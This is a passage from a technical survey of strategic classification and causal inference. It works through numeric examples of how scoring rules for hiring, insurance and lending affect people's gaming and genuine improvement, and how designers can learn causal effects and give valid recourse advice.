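That ratio, 0.5, overstates the feature's effect on skill. If the employer gave people bugs to fix until each had made one more contribution, their skill would rise by 0.4. The 0.5 is the effect of changing the rule, because people who faced the higher weight became half a unit more skilled. A larger experiment would estimate the 0.5 more precisely but wouldn't reveal that a fifth of it came from books.

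Harris and colleagues write that exclusion holds by design, which is true in their model because effort changes only observable features. They acknowledge that the instrument fails in Shavit and colleagues' model, where people can also change hidden features. They suggest that that model suits car insurance, since drivers can become more careful in ways the insurer doesn't see, and that their own suits university admissions, since students can't easily change their social background. But even if students' background is fixed, exclusion fails if two years of preparation gives them study habits that help them at college but don't show up in their grades or SAT scores.

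Padding causes a different problem. If half of the extra contributions are padding and teach nothing, the ratio falls to half the effect of a genuine contribution. Another weight may change the mix of genuine contributions and padding, and so change the ratio.

### Raising outcomes, predicting them and explaining them

An employer that only wants more skilled applicants may not need β. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the aims of raising the average outcome, predicting people's outcomes accurately after they have responded to the scoring rule, and recovering the *causal parameters*, meaning the effect of each feature on the outcome.

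In their model, the score is a weighted sum of the visible features. One action can change several features, including hidden ones, and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. Everyone who responds to the score has the same actions available. Under these assumptions, every feature changes in proportion to the weights, whether or not the designer can see it. Doubling a weight doubles the improvement it causes, and the effect of two weights together is the sum of their separate effects.

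Suppose the employer sees contributions and coding test scores. A weight of 1 on contributions alone raises skill by 0.6, and a weight of 1 on test scores alone raises it by 0.8. Weights of u and v then raise it by

0.6u + 0.8v.

The weights need a limit, because otherwise the employer could always do better by doubling them. Shavit and colleagues require u² + v² to be at most 1. The best weights are then proportional to the two gains, so u = 0.6, v = 0.8, and skill rises by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0.

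The employer has found the best rule of this kind without learning the effect of any feature. The test score may have no effect on skill, and the whole 0.8 may come from the practice people did to raise their scores. With d visible features, the method takes d + 1 trials, one without a reward and one for each feature. The designer can run the trials at the same time on different groups, and doesn't need to know what the hidden features are or how many there are.

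Shavit and colleagues use a car insurer to show how the aims can conflict. The insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving affect safety. People who buy a new car drive more defensively to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle helps people anticipate motorcyclists, but also makes them thrill-seekers. Minivan drivers are often careful parents.

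| Feature the insurer rewards | Aim it serves | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | raising safety | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | predicting safety | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | recovering causal parameters | −1 |

The last column follows from the numbers in the example when the insurer gives one feature a weight of 1. A licence adds 1 to safety, but the recklessness that comes with getting it subtracts 2. Car ownership is the feature to reward if the insurer wants fewer accidents, even though it does not itself affect safety and rewarding it makes the insurer's predictions worse. The predictions get worse because customers who owned cars all along are no safer than before.

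The three aims can conflict even when every feature is visible. Shavit and colleagues write that the true causal parameters serve all three in this case, but their own formula implies this only in special cases. Suppose a contribution and a course add equally to skill, and a unit of effort produces two contributions or one course. A weight of u raises contributions by 4u, because applicants put in 2u units of effort and each unit produces two contributions. The same weight on courses raises them by only u. The rule that raises skill most therefore gives contributions four times the weight of courses, although their effects on skill are equal.

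To predict outcomes, the designer has to estimate both how people would have done without the rule and how much their response to it changes the outcome, and a rule may be good at one and bad at the other. Shavit and colleagues can find the best compromise efficiently if a rule fitted to people who aren't responding overestimates the gain from their responses. To recover the causal parameters, they need every relevant feature to be visible. They then publish rules that make people change features that usually move together, and run an ordinary regression on the more varied data.

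### What ordinary retraining reveals

Many organisations vary their scoring rules without planning an experiment, because they re-estimate them as new data come in. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows that this re-estimation can reveal which features matter. In its example, a university notices that students do better if their parents came to the visit day in an expensive make of car. If the university rewards the car, families will rent one. Cars will then predict success less well, and the next version of the formula will give them less weight.

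The same thing can happen to the employer. Suppose every past applicant had exactly as many conference badges as contributions. Each contribution adds 1 to skill and a badge adds nothing. The old records fit any two weights that add up to 1, and the employer happens to choose ½ and ½. Badges are easier to get, so every new applicant collects an extra one. The rule predicts that skill will be ½ higher, but skill hasn't changed. When the employer repeats the regression on old and new records together, only weights of 1 on contributions and 0 on badges fit, so the next applicants have a reason to contribute.

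Retraining can also get stuck, because the designer learns only about features that people change. In another of Bechavod and colleagues' examples, one feature (call it contributions) adds 1 to the outcome and another (call it courses) adds 2. Suppose that they take equal effort and that nobody has any of either yet. If the first rule gives contributions the higher weight, everybody adds a contribution and nobody takes a course. The regression correctly finds that a contribution is worth 1. Any weight on courses fits the data equally well, and a common tie-breaker is to choose the smallest weights, which gives courses a weight of 0. So nobody takes a course the next year either, and the employer never discovers that courses are worth more.

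Bechavod and colleagues solve this by breaking ties the other way. Among the rules that fit the data, the designer picks one that gives a large weight to a feature nobody has yet changed. People will then have changed all d features after at most d rounds. But this brings back some of the problem that retraining was supposed to avoid. They object to testing features one at a time because a bank may not want to ignore most of what it knows about its customers just to learn the effect of one feature. The bank may also be reluctant to base loans on a feature for which it has no evidence.

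Despite its title, the paper assumes that the changes people make are real. Cheating in an exam raises the mark without raising mastery, whether or not honest study would have helped, so a designer can't learn from it whether studying for the exam improves mastery. Harris and colleagues add that Bechavod and colleagues' setting has no confounders, which is why ordinary regression works there. If a love of programming affects both contributions and skill, an employer that keeps repeating its regression will keep attributing some of that love's effect on skill to contributions.

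### Finding the causal graph with rewards

Yan and colleagues use a series of rules to recover the whole causal graph. Their simplest method rewards one feature at a time and checks which relationships in the data stay the same. The two earlier models, one in which skill comes first and one in which practice comes first, fit the same records, and in both, applicants with X = 3 have a mean skill of 1.5. Suppose a reward leads everyone to add one unit of contributions. If practice comes first, skill depends on contributions as before, so the mean skill at X = 3 is still 1.5. If skill comes first, the people now at 3 would have been at 2 without the reward, and their mean skill is 1.

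The method applies this check to every linked pair of variables. When it finds a variable that none of the remaining ones cause, it draws arrows from that variable to its neighbours, sets it aside and repeats the process with the rest. Ten rules are enough for ten features. The method works only if people's costs are such that they always respond to a reward for a feature by changing that feature directly, at least a little. A second algorithm allows more kinds of cost but may need n(n − 1)/2 rules for n features, or 45 for ten. It rewards only the part of a feature that the feature's suspected causes don't predict, such as the amount by which a test score exceeds what the applicant's contributions predict. If no other variable in the remaining group then changes on average, the feature has no effect on any of them.

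Both methods assume that there are no hidden confounders, that the designer already knows which variables are linked, and that there is enough data to ignore sampling error. They also assume that the applicants know the causal graph the employer is trying to discover. This is a lot to assume for an employer that only wants to raise skill. Shavit and colleagues' method needs eleven trials for ten features and tolerates hidden features, but it depends on linear effects. The graph is more useful to a designer that wants to compare many compromises between prediction and improvement. Once the designer knows the graph, the equations and people's costs, it can calculate the results of each compromise without more trials.

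### Seeing only the people who get in

The discussion so far assumes that the employer tests everybody. Most employers find out how good people are only after hiring them, and in that case even randomising the scoring rule can give misleading results.

Suppose nobody changes anything in response to the rules. The employer randomly splits the applicants into two halves, ranks one by contributions and the other by test scores, and hires the top half of each. The people hired on contributions average 60 points of skill, and those hired on test scores average 65. The test-score rule picked better people but didn't raise anyone's skill, so an employer who compared only the people hired could mistake the 5-point difference for improvement. Random assignment made the two groups of applicants alike, but the two groups of employees differ because the employer selected them by different rules.

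*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) shows that the scoring rule is no longer a valid instrument when the designer sees outcomes only for the people it selects. The paper proposes a fix for designers who select by rank. The employer publishes one set of weights to one group of applicants and doubles every weight for another group. If everybody responds alike, all the applicants in a group raise their scores by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The employer therefore hires the same kinds of people from both groups, and any difference in skill between the two sets of employees comes from the stronger reward. If the employees from the second group have, on average, one more contribution and 0.4 more skill, the effect of a contribution on skill is 0.4. To learn the effects of several features, the employer needs several such pairs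 of groups, with the weights in different proportions for each pair.

This repair requires applicants to work harder when the employer doubles every weight, even though an applicant with a given record keeps the same rank, and so has the same chance of a job. If the job is all she wants, she has no reason to work harder. Vo and colleagues assume that she values a high score for its own sake, so in their model she does. That assumption might suit a scheme in which the score also sets a starting bonus, but not one in which it only decides who is hired.

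The causal effects are even harder to learn when several employers compete for the same people. Applicants respond to all the rules at once and can accept only one job, so the people one company hires depend on the other companies' weights. Vo and colleagues prove that their method works if all the companies select by rank and rescale their weights in the same rounds. In a simulation with three companies, estimates improved for all three when the last company joined the other two in doing this. They propose that a regulator coordinate the rescaling.

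Where possible, it would be simpler to measure the outcome for a random sample of all applicants, including those the employer rejects. An employer can give rejected applicants a test, but a lender can't find out whether somebody would have repaid a loan without making it.

Selection also changes what the designer wants, because the skill of the people hired depends both on whom the rule picks and on how much it improves them. Vo and colleagues show that the best rule for a designer who selects is generally a compromise between picking skilled people and improving them, and that this rule can even discourage improvement.

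### Scores that change the outcome directly

Suppose managers put new employees with high scores on the best projects, where they learn more. The scoring rule then has an effect on skill that doesn't go through anybody's contributions, so exclusion fails again. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies effects of this kind. In its main example, a bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

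A designer who has always used the same rule can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features. Suppose the employer's score has always equalled the number of contributions, so S = X, and each extra contribution goes with 1 more unit of skill after a year in the job. The contributions might account for all of that unit, or each contribution might add 0.4 and each point of score 0.6. If the employer doubles the score to S = 2X, each extra contribution will go with 1 more unit of skill in the first case and 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6 in the second. More records under the old rule won't distinguish the two cases, because everyone with three contributions will still have a score of 3.

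Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records are enough:

- **The score contains random noise.** Some organisations add it to protect privacy. People with the same features then get different scores, and the employer can compare them.
- **The score takes only a few values, such as pass and fail.** If contributions affect skill smoothly, a sudden jump in skill at the pass mark must come from passing.
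- **The score is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect is.** Suppose S = X + X², a contribution affects skill in a straight line, and skill turns out to follow X + 0.6X². The curve can come only from the score, so a point of score adds 0.6 and a contribution adds the remaining 0.4.

The last two each rely on an assumption about shape. If the direct effect of contributions is itself curved, the calculation gives the wrong answer, and data from a single rule can't reveal the mistake. The jump at the pass mark is more trustworthy, but without further assumptions it applies only to people near the mark.

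In tests on American census data with simulated effects, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trained models to predict outcomes from features and scores. Including the old score improved predictions about a new rule when any one of these conditions held, but made them worse when the score was a fixed function that met none of them. All of this requires the designer to have recorded the scores people received. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, treats identification as an important practical obstacle when designers learn from observational data.

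The model assumes that features don't change in response to the rule, so it leaves out the behaviour that makes strategic classification difficult. An employer's rule may lead applicants to contribute more and managers to favour high scorers. An experiment that varies the rule measures the sum of these two effects, provided that the employer randomises the rule before people respond and managers treat the scores as they normally would.

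### When people respond differently

Even if all three conditions for an instrument hold, the ratio may not be the average effect of a contribution. Harris and colleagues let people differ in how easily they can change their features, but assume that a given change affects everybody's outcome equally. Suppose instead that half of applicants are students and half have full-time jobs:

| | Extra contributions | Skill from each | Rise in skill |
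|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| People with jobs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The ratio is 0.4, while the average effect of a contribution is 0.3. Students count three times as much as workers in the ratio because they respond three times as much. An employer that used the ratio to predict the effect of paying for workers' open-source time would expect four times the true gain.

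The ratio can even have the wrong sign if the reward discourages some people. Suppose half of applicants make two more contributions and gain 0.1 in skill from each. The other half, who used to contribute for pleasure, resent the reward and make one fewer, which lowers their skill by 0.5. On average, contributions rise by 0.5 and skill falls by 0.15, so the ratio is −0.3, even though contributing improves everyone's skill. The employer would be right to drop the rule, but it could mistakenly conclude that contributing harms skill. It can find some differences like these between people by comparing results for students, workers and other groups, as long as it records the groups before it announces the rules.

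### Rules the designer hasn't tried

An experiment that varies the scoring rule identifies the effects of the rules it tests. Any further conclusion depends on a model of how people respond, and according to the Lucas critique, the way they respond may change with the rule. For example, Shavit and colleagues assume that doubling a weight doubles the response, but this fails once the reward is large enough to make writing a script worthwhile.

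Combining rewards can go wrong too. In the example with gains of 0.6 and 0.8, the employer calculated that the best combination would raise skill by 1.0. But if applicants have only a few free evenings, either reward alone may fill them all, and the two together might then raise skill no more than the reward for test scores alone. The employer can find out by running a trial of the calculated rule against the best one it has already tried. Only this trial measures the improvement from the rule the employer intends to use, and the measurement doesn't depend on the model behind the calculation being right.

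Small changes to the scoring rule are safer than large ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, in a simple linear case, a designer who ignores how scores influence outcomes has extra squared error that grows with the square of the gap between old and new scores, so doubling the gap quadruples the extra error. They recommend using estimates from past data to guide gradual updates, and being cautious when applying those estimates to a very different rule.

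### The people who are scored during the experiment

All these methods learn by applying rules that may be bad. In the simplest version of Shavit and colleagues' procedure, the car insurer would reward one group of customers for having motorcycle licences, and would discover the harm when those customers started having more accidents. Shavit and colleagues warn that exploration substantially reduces accuracy in the short term. They recommend their methods where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness, rather than where they take years, as with careers.

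Harris and colleagues acknowledge that random rules may seem unfair, and suggest keeping the weights close to a reasonable rule. This protects applicants but slows learning. Under their bound on the estimation error, an employer who halves the spread of the weights needs about sixteen times as many applicants for the same guarantee. For a lender, even small variations may be unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising a credit score would amount to assigning interest rates at random, and that regulation is currently an obstacle.

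Yan and colleagues leave open how a designer can keep its losses low while discovering the graph. In simulations on simple chains of variables, their method led to smaller cumulative losses than a standard search that adjusted the rule by trial and error, but they do not guarantee that the losses will be small.

An employer can sometimes run the experiment without changing its hiring rule. It could offer randomly chosen people different payments per contribution, much as the researchers in Kenya paid people for changing how they used their phones. Nobody would lose a job because of an experimental weight. But people may do things for a job that they wouldn't do for a small payment, such as padding their records, so the results would show how they respond to the payment and only suggest how they would respond to the hiring rule.

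## Should a score use only the causes of the outcome?

An employer that has worked out what causes skill still has to decide what to do with features that merely go with it. Suppose it knows how much each applicant has practised, P, and how she scored on a take-home coding test, T. Her skill, Y, is what it wants to predict, and

Y := P + U and T := Y + V,

where P, U and V are independent bell curves centred on zero, with variances 1, 1 and ½. Practice is a cause of skill, and the test score is a symptom of it, meaning one of its effects.

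| What the employer uses | Best prediction of skill | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | P | 1 |
| Test score only | 0.8T | 0.4 |
| Both | ⅓P + ⅔T | 0.33 |

The symptom predicts the outcome much better than the cause does, so an employer that drops the test triples its error. Symptoms often predict better than any single cause because they reflect the combined effect of the many influences on the outcome.

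Now suppose half of the applicants get leaked questions, which add 3 points to their test scores. The formula that uses both features overrates each of these applicants by 2, and its mean squared error rises from 0.33 to 2.33. The error of the practice-only formula stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if people respond by practising more, because each extra unit of practice adds a unit of skill, as the formula predicts.

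The argument for using only causes is that effort spent on a cause can improve the outcome, and that the relationship between cause and outcome still holds when people change their behaviour. The argument against is that leaving out symptoms makes the score less accurate. An employer that drops a symptom, such as a test score, may also lose some improvement, since rewarding the test can lead people to practise for it.

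The relationship holds only if no confounder is behind it. In the earlier example, a contribution went with 0.9 more skill in the records but added only 0.4. Contributions did cause skill, but an employer that scored people only on contributions would have predicted badly once a reward got them to contribute more.

### Two shifts in the data

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, study the case where a designer wants accurate predictions but people's responses can change the true outcome. They show that these responses change both how common each combination of features is and the relationship between features and outcomes.

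Suppose half of applicants have low test scores and half have high ones, and that 20% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers are skilled. A reward then leads all the low scorers to get high scores. If they did so by learning what high scorers know, 80% of all applicants are now skilled, the same rate as among the original high scorers, so only the mix of scores has changed. If they used leaked questions, only 50% of people with high scores are skilled, and the employer's old formula overestimates their skill. Góis and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a score based on causes is affected only by the change in the mix, while other scores are also affected by the shift that gaming produces.

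*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the same two shifts almost the other way round, with gaming affecting only the mix of features and improvement also affecting the relationship between features and outcome. That is right if we compare people's outcomes with their original features, because learning makes a low scorer more skilled and cheating does not. But an employer that refits its formula sees the new features, so for its purposes gaming, not improvement, changes the relationship.

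### When applicants can work their way out of doubt

Under some conditions, a score based only on causes loses no accuracy. In the model of Góis and colleagues, some features cause the outcome, and others are *spurious*, meaning they predict the outcome only because a hidden variable U affects both. In their loan example, income affects repayment, while education may predict repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both.

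For the employer, let U be talent. A talented applicant needs 6 units of practice to be skilled, and an untalented one needs 10. The employer can't see talent, but talented people tend to have conference badges.

| Practice | Talented | Untalented |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | unskilled | unskilled |
| From 6 up to 10 | skilled | unskilled |
| 10 or more | skilled | skilled |

The middle row is what Góis and colleagues call the *ambiguous domain*, meaning the values of the causal features at which the hidden variable can change the outcome. If nobody responded to the score, an employer that looked only at practice would make mistakes there at any threshold.

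Suppose instead that the employer accepts everyone with at least 10 units, that each unit of practice costs an applicant 1, and that the job is worth δ to her. Applicants will then add up to δ units to reach the threshold. If δ is 2, those with 8 or 9 units practice until they have 10 and become skilled if they weren't already, but talented people with 7 units stay where they are, and the employer wrongly rejects them. If δ is 4, everybody in the ambiguous domain reaches 10. Everyone the employer accepts is then skilled, and everyone it rejects has fewer than 6 units and is unskilled, so the error is zero. The error stays at zero if the job is worth 5 or 50, because the extra people who reach the threshold also become skilled.

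Their theorem extends this to any number of causal features. It assumes that a change that helps a person with one value of U never harms a person with another, that some limited change can lift anyone out of doubt, whatever their U, and that the cost of a change is its distance. Under these assumptions, some rule based only on causes makes no errors, for every δ above a finite level.

A rule that counts a badge as 4 units of practice is also perfect, as long as only talented people have badges and nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. But if a badge costs 1, an untalented applicant with 6 units will buy one instead of practising, and the employer will hire somebody who can't do the job.

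A rule with zero error can still be bad for applicants. A talented person with 7 units is already skilled but has to put in 3 more to prove it. Góis and colleagues acknowledge that the rule works by being "overly demanding". The theorem also requires a limit on the hidden variable's influence. If talent followed a bell curve, some people at every level of practice would be untalented enough to fail, so no amount of effort could prove that someone was skilled.

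Góis and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with one causal feature, one spurious feature and a hidden variable that takes two values. They searched for the most accurate linear rule at each δ, accounting for people's responses. The best rule gave weight to the spurious feature when δ was small, but that weight fell to zero as δ grew. They then let applicants value acceptance more than the designer had planned for. The rule based on causes still made no errors if it had been fitted to a large enough δ, while rules that used the spurious feature did badly. Because the data came from the model that the theorem assumes, the simulations illustrate the result but don't show how often real outcomes have a limited zone of doubt.

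### When doubt never disappears

If chance affects the outcome everywhere, the argument for causes becomes one about worst cases. Góis and colleagues measure error here by *cross-entropy*. A designer who gave probability q to what actually happened loses −log q, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. They split the average loss after people have responded into three parts:

- **Incomplete information error:** the loss that remains even for the best formula using the available features, because the hidden variable is missing.
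- **Transfer error:** the extra loss from using a formula fitted to the old data instead of one fitted to the new.
- **Entropy:** the randomness that would remain even if the designer could see the hidden variable.

Take an extreme case, in which talent is a fair coin flip, talented people are skilled and nobody else is. Before anyone responds, half of applicants have a badge, and 99% of those who do and 1% of those who don't are skilled. A formula that uses the badge says 99% or 1%. One that uses only causes has nothing to go on and says 50% for everybody. Then everybody gets a badge. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

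| | Incomplete information | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge formula, before | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Badge formula, after | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Causes only, before and after | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The entropy is zero in this example because talent fully determines the outcome. If the badge had been an even better predictor, so that the formula gave 99.99%, the total loss afterwards would be about 4.6. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that the best causal formula has no transfer error, and that its loss can't exceed a limit set by the uncertainty about U and about the outcome. Formulas that use every feature have no such limit.

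However, the first row matters as much as the second. As long as people leave their badges alone, an employer that ignores the badges has more than ten times the loss of one that uses them. Transfer error comes from using an old formula on new data, so an employer that can refit its formula after people have responded can remove the error and still use whatever information the badges provide. The theorem is most useful to a designer who has to get the formula right the first time, such as a lender who won't see repayments for years.

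Góis and colleagues also ask whether applicants gain when the designer starts to anticipate their responses. In the short term they lose, because the designer raises its demands and accepts fewer people. They may still gain if it hurts them to get something they can't handle, as when a borrower loses her home. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, the new rule makes 20% of applicants improve where they used to game, and it turns away another 10% who would have got in by gaming and then failed. If the extra effort averages 0.05 over everybody, applicants as a group gain when failing costs more than

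(0.05 + 0.10) / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.5.

The numerator is what they lose in effort and acceptances, and the denominator is the share of people who no longer fail. So the harm from a failure only has to be half the value of an acceptance.

### Assuming that the records stay true

A designer can avoid sorting features into causes and symptoms by assuming that the relationship in the records holds for every feature. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did about internships. They also assume that the chance of being qualified rises with a weighted sum of the features, and that each feature has a fixed cost per unit.

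Under these assumptions, three thresholds can be put in order. In one example, applicants are spread evenly over a scale, and the share who are skilled rises in an S-shaped curve from 12% at 40 to 50% at 50 and 88% at 60. Any applicant will move up the scale by as much as 10 points to get accepted.

- If nobody responded, the best threshold would be 50, where skilled people start to outnumber unskilled ones.
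- If people climbed but their skill stayed the same, it would be 60, since exactly the people who started at 50 or above can reach it.
- If people climb and their skill rises as the curve predicts, the best threshold works out at about 58.

The last threshold lies between the others for any rising curve. A designer should set it above 50, because people stop improving once they reach the threshold, and a higher one leads them to gain more skill. It needn't be as high as 60, because some people who would have been accepted by mistake become qualified as they improve. Shrivastava and colleagues also show that the number of records needed to learn a good rule grows only in proportion to the number of features, if the designer knows or can estimate the curve.

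Treating every feature as a cause is most dangerous when the feature people change is not one. In the model, everyone who responds changes the same single feature, the one that raises the score most for the money or effort it takes. If that feature is a badge that anyone can buy, none of the improvement the model predicts will happen, even if all the other features are causes.

### Keeping manipulable data, but trusting it less

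A score can give a symptom partial weight instead of using it fully or dropping it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the economists Frankel and Kartik (2022) show why a designer should deliberately put less weight on data that people can manipulate than seems warranted.

In a small version of the argument, an applicant's test score without a reward equals her skill Y, which has variance 1. If the employer gives the score a weight of w, she gains wa by adding a points, which takes effort a²/(2g). Here g is her knack for gaming, which is unrelated to her skill and has variance 2 across applicants. She maximises wa − a²/(2g) by adding a = wg points, so the employer sees a score of Y + wg.

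The employer predicts her skill as w times this score, less a constant that removes the average inflation. If everybody gamed by the same amount, that would solve the problem. But the employer can't remove the differences in g, so the prediction is wrong by (1 − w)Y for using too little of the score and by w² times her departure from the average g. The mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + 2w⁴.

It is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives 4w³ + w = 1, or w = ½.

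| Weight on the test score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (drop the test) | 1 |
| ½ | 0.38 |
| ⅔ | 0.51 |
| 1 (trust it as before) | 2 |

The table includes a row for ⅔ because an employer using a weight of ½ will be tempted to switch to it. When the weight is ½, the scores have variance 1.5, and a regression of skill on those scores gives a slope of 1/1.5 = ⅔, so ½ looks too low. But if the employer raises the weight to ⅔, people game more, and the error grows from 0.38 to 0.51. An employer that keeps refitting the regression ends up at a weight of about 0.59 and an error of 0.41. To get a smaller error, it has to commit to a weight below the regression slope, such as ½.

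Statisticians often shrink the weights in a regression so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in one data set too closely. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study how this shrinking also limits the damage when people later manipulate the features at a known cost.

Both papers treat manipulation as pure gaming, so their compromise concerns accuracy and gives no credit for any skill that people gain. Still, it suggests that whether a feature is a cause is the wrong test for including it. The harm to predictions depends on how easily, and how unequally, people can fake the feature. A supervised exam is only a symptom of skill, but it deserves a heavy weight because it is hard to fake. If an employer's only evidence of practice is the applicant's own count of her hours, it should give that count very little weight, even though practice is a cause of skill.

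### Advice to people who were turned down

A designer also faces the choice between causes and symptoms when telling rejected applicants what to change. Researchers call such advice *algorithmic recourse*. Its simplest form, the *counterfactual explanation*, describes the smallest change to an applicant's features that would have led to acceptance.

Advice to change one thing can fail because that change leads to others. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. A woman whose income exceeds her spending by only ½ would hear that she needs to earn ½ more. But if she spends half of any extra income, she has to earn 1 more, and if she spends all of it, no rise in pay will get her the loan. *Causal recourse* accounts for these knock-on effects.

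Both kinds of advice are meant to change the decision, whether or not the applicant becomes any better at the job. König and colleagues imagine a company whose model favours people who have a master's degree in software engineering and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to take the degree or to make regular commits (recorded changes to code). The degree would teach her something, but she could install a tool that generates commits every day without improving her skills.

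König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) proposed *improvement-focused causal recourse*. It recommends the easiest action that gives the applicant a high enough chance of actually being qualified, so it recommends only changes to the causes of being qualified. If the score is accurate, an applicant who becomes qualified will probably get a favorable decision too.

The method has an individual version and a subpopulation version. To see the difference, suppose that skill is practice plus a personal factor, Y := P + U, where U follows a bell curve centred on zero. A supervised test measures skill exactly, and the job requires a skill of 3. An applicant has 1 unit of practice and a test score of 0, so her U is −1.

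In the individual version, the employer uses everything observed about her and advises her to practise until she has 4 units. The subpopulation version relies on average effects among similar people. It can't use her test score, because practice would change it, so it treats her U as unknown. If the target is a 50% chance of being qualified, the advice is to reach 3 units. She does, her skill rises to 2, and she is still not qualified. Somebody with the same practice but a test score of 2 would get the same advice and practise one unit more than he needed.

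The individual version requires the complete structural causal model, including every equation, and even unlimited experiments may not be enough to determine it. The subpopulation version requires only the causal graph and data, and a designer can check its averages with an ordinary experiment.

### Advice that stops working when people follow it

An applicant who spends two years on a degree because she was advised to needs that advice to still hold when she reapplies, but the designer may have refit the model by then. König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if the best new model would still accept everyone the old model would accept, however many people in the new data had received advice. They prove that, if there are no hidden confounders, advice can be invalid only if it changes variables that the outcome affects or if its content depends on such variables.

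Advice to change an effect of the outcome is the more obvious problem. Suppose skill equals practice plus luck, and a test score equals skill plus more luck, with both kinds of luck equally variable. The best prediction of skill then weighs practice and the test score equally. If each averages zero and the employer accepts applicants whose practice and test score add up to at least zero, the employer will tell an applicant with −1 on practice and −½ on the test to raise her test score to 1. When many applicants do this by drilling for the test, the test score predicts skill less well. The employer then refits the model, which gives more weight to practice, and rejects her again.

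More surprisingly, advice can fail when it concerns only causes. König and colleagues give an example in which half of applicants have a degree, and applicants' levels of autonomy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are.

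The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It accepts people with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The rejected people all have autonomy below 0.55. They follow the advice to get a degree, but only the 18% with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified. Their data look the same as those of people who already had degrees. If they make up a fifth of the data when the employer refits its model, only 43% of people with degrees are qualified, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one before the advice.

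The problem is that the rejection showed that these people had low autonomy, and nothing in their new records does. König and colleagues identify two situations in which this can't happen. In one, the unmeasured influences are drawn afresh before the next attempt, so the old rejection no longer gives any information about them. In the other, the records give the same information about those influences before and after the change. That holds if, for instance, the influences simply add to the effect of the measured causes. An applicant who scored 2 points below what her practice predicted will then still score 2 points below the new prediction after more practice. In both situations, advice that leaves the effects alone stays valid.

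König and colleagues tested the three kinds of advice in simulations, including one fitted to data on university students' grades. A third of the data for the refitted models came from people who had followed the advice. With counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse, acceptance rates among these people fell sharply, by nearly 80% in the university case. With improvement-focused advice, the rates stayed the same in every setting, even in those the theory doesn't cover. The contrast was this large partly because the simulations made effects easier to change than causes, which ensured that the other two methods would recommend changing effects. That assumption seems realistic for GitHub commits and degrees, but less so when all the features are hard to fake.

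### Refitting again and again

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, follow the process over many rounds. In each round, the designer publishes a linear score, people take the actions it makes worthwhile, and the designer refits the score to the result. They look for a *stable* score, one that refitting leaves unchanged.

One feature is enough to see what can happen. Suppose that badges and skill both average zero, that badges have variance 1, and that each badge goes with 0.9 more skill in the records but really adds b. If badges have a weight of w in the score, everyone acquires kw more of them, where k is large if badges are easy to get. Fitting the score again gives a new weight of

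(0.9 + bk²w²) / (1 + k²w²).

This is an average of the 0.9 from the records and the true effect b, and it moves towards b as people respond more strongly. If badges do nothing for skill and k is 1, the weight settles at about 0.64. If k is 5, it never settles and ends up alternating between 0.85 and 0.05. When badges count heavily, everybody collects them, so the next year they count for almost nothing. Nobody then bothers to collect them, so they predict skill rather well and the employer gives them a high weight again.

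Avasarala and colleagues prove that refitting converges if responses are weak enough. The guarantee is of little practical use. With the constants they estimated from their data, it covers only responses about a hundred million times weaker than strength 1 on their scale, and their experiments used strengths up to 15. On simulated loan data, refitting converged at lower strengths and failed at 5 and above. On data about 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, it converged within a few rounds at every strength they tried. On both datasets, a version that adjusts the score a little at a time moved steadily towards stability. The stable scores were close to the best found in a long search, and their advantage over a score that ignores people's responses grew as the responses got stronger.

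The Taiwanese results are weaker evidence about real borrowers than the size of the data set suggests. The researchers replaced each customer's record of default with a probability from a regression, estimated the causal effects by regression too, and calculated how customers would respond. Nobody in the data changed anything because of advice. The experiments also can't show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the causes, because they compare against a score that ignores responses altogether. In this model, everyone facing a given score changes by the same amount. Adding a constant term to the score would therefore absorb the shift in the badge example and leave the weight at 0.9.

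### What a designer can tell one applicant

Advice is harder to support with data than a score because it is a claim about what will happen to a particular person. Plečko and colleagues work out how much advice the records can justify if there are no hidden confounders. Their main condition, *post-recourse stability*, requires lasting influences such as ability to stay the same and passing ones such as sleep to follow the same distribution at both attempts.

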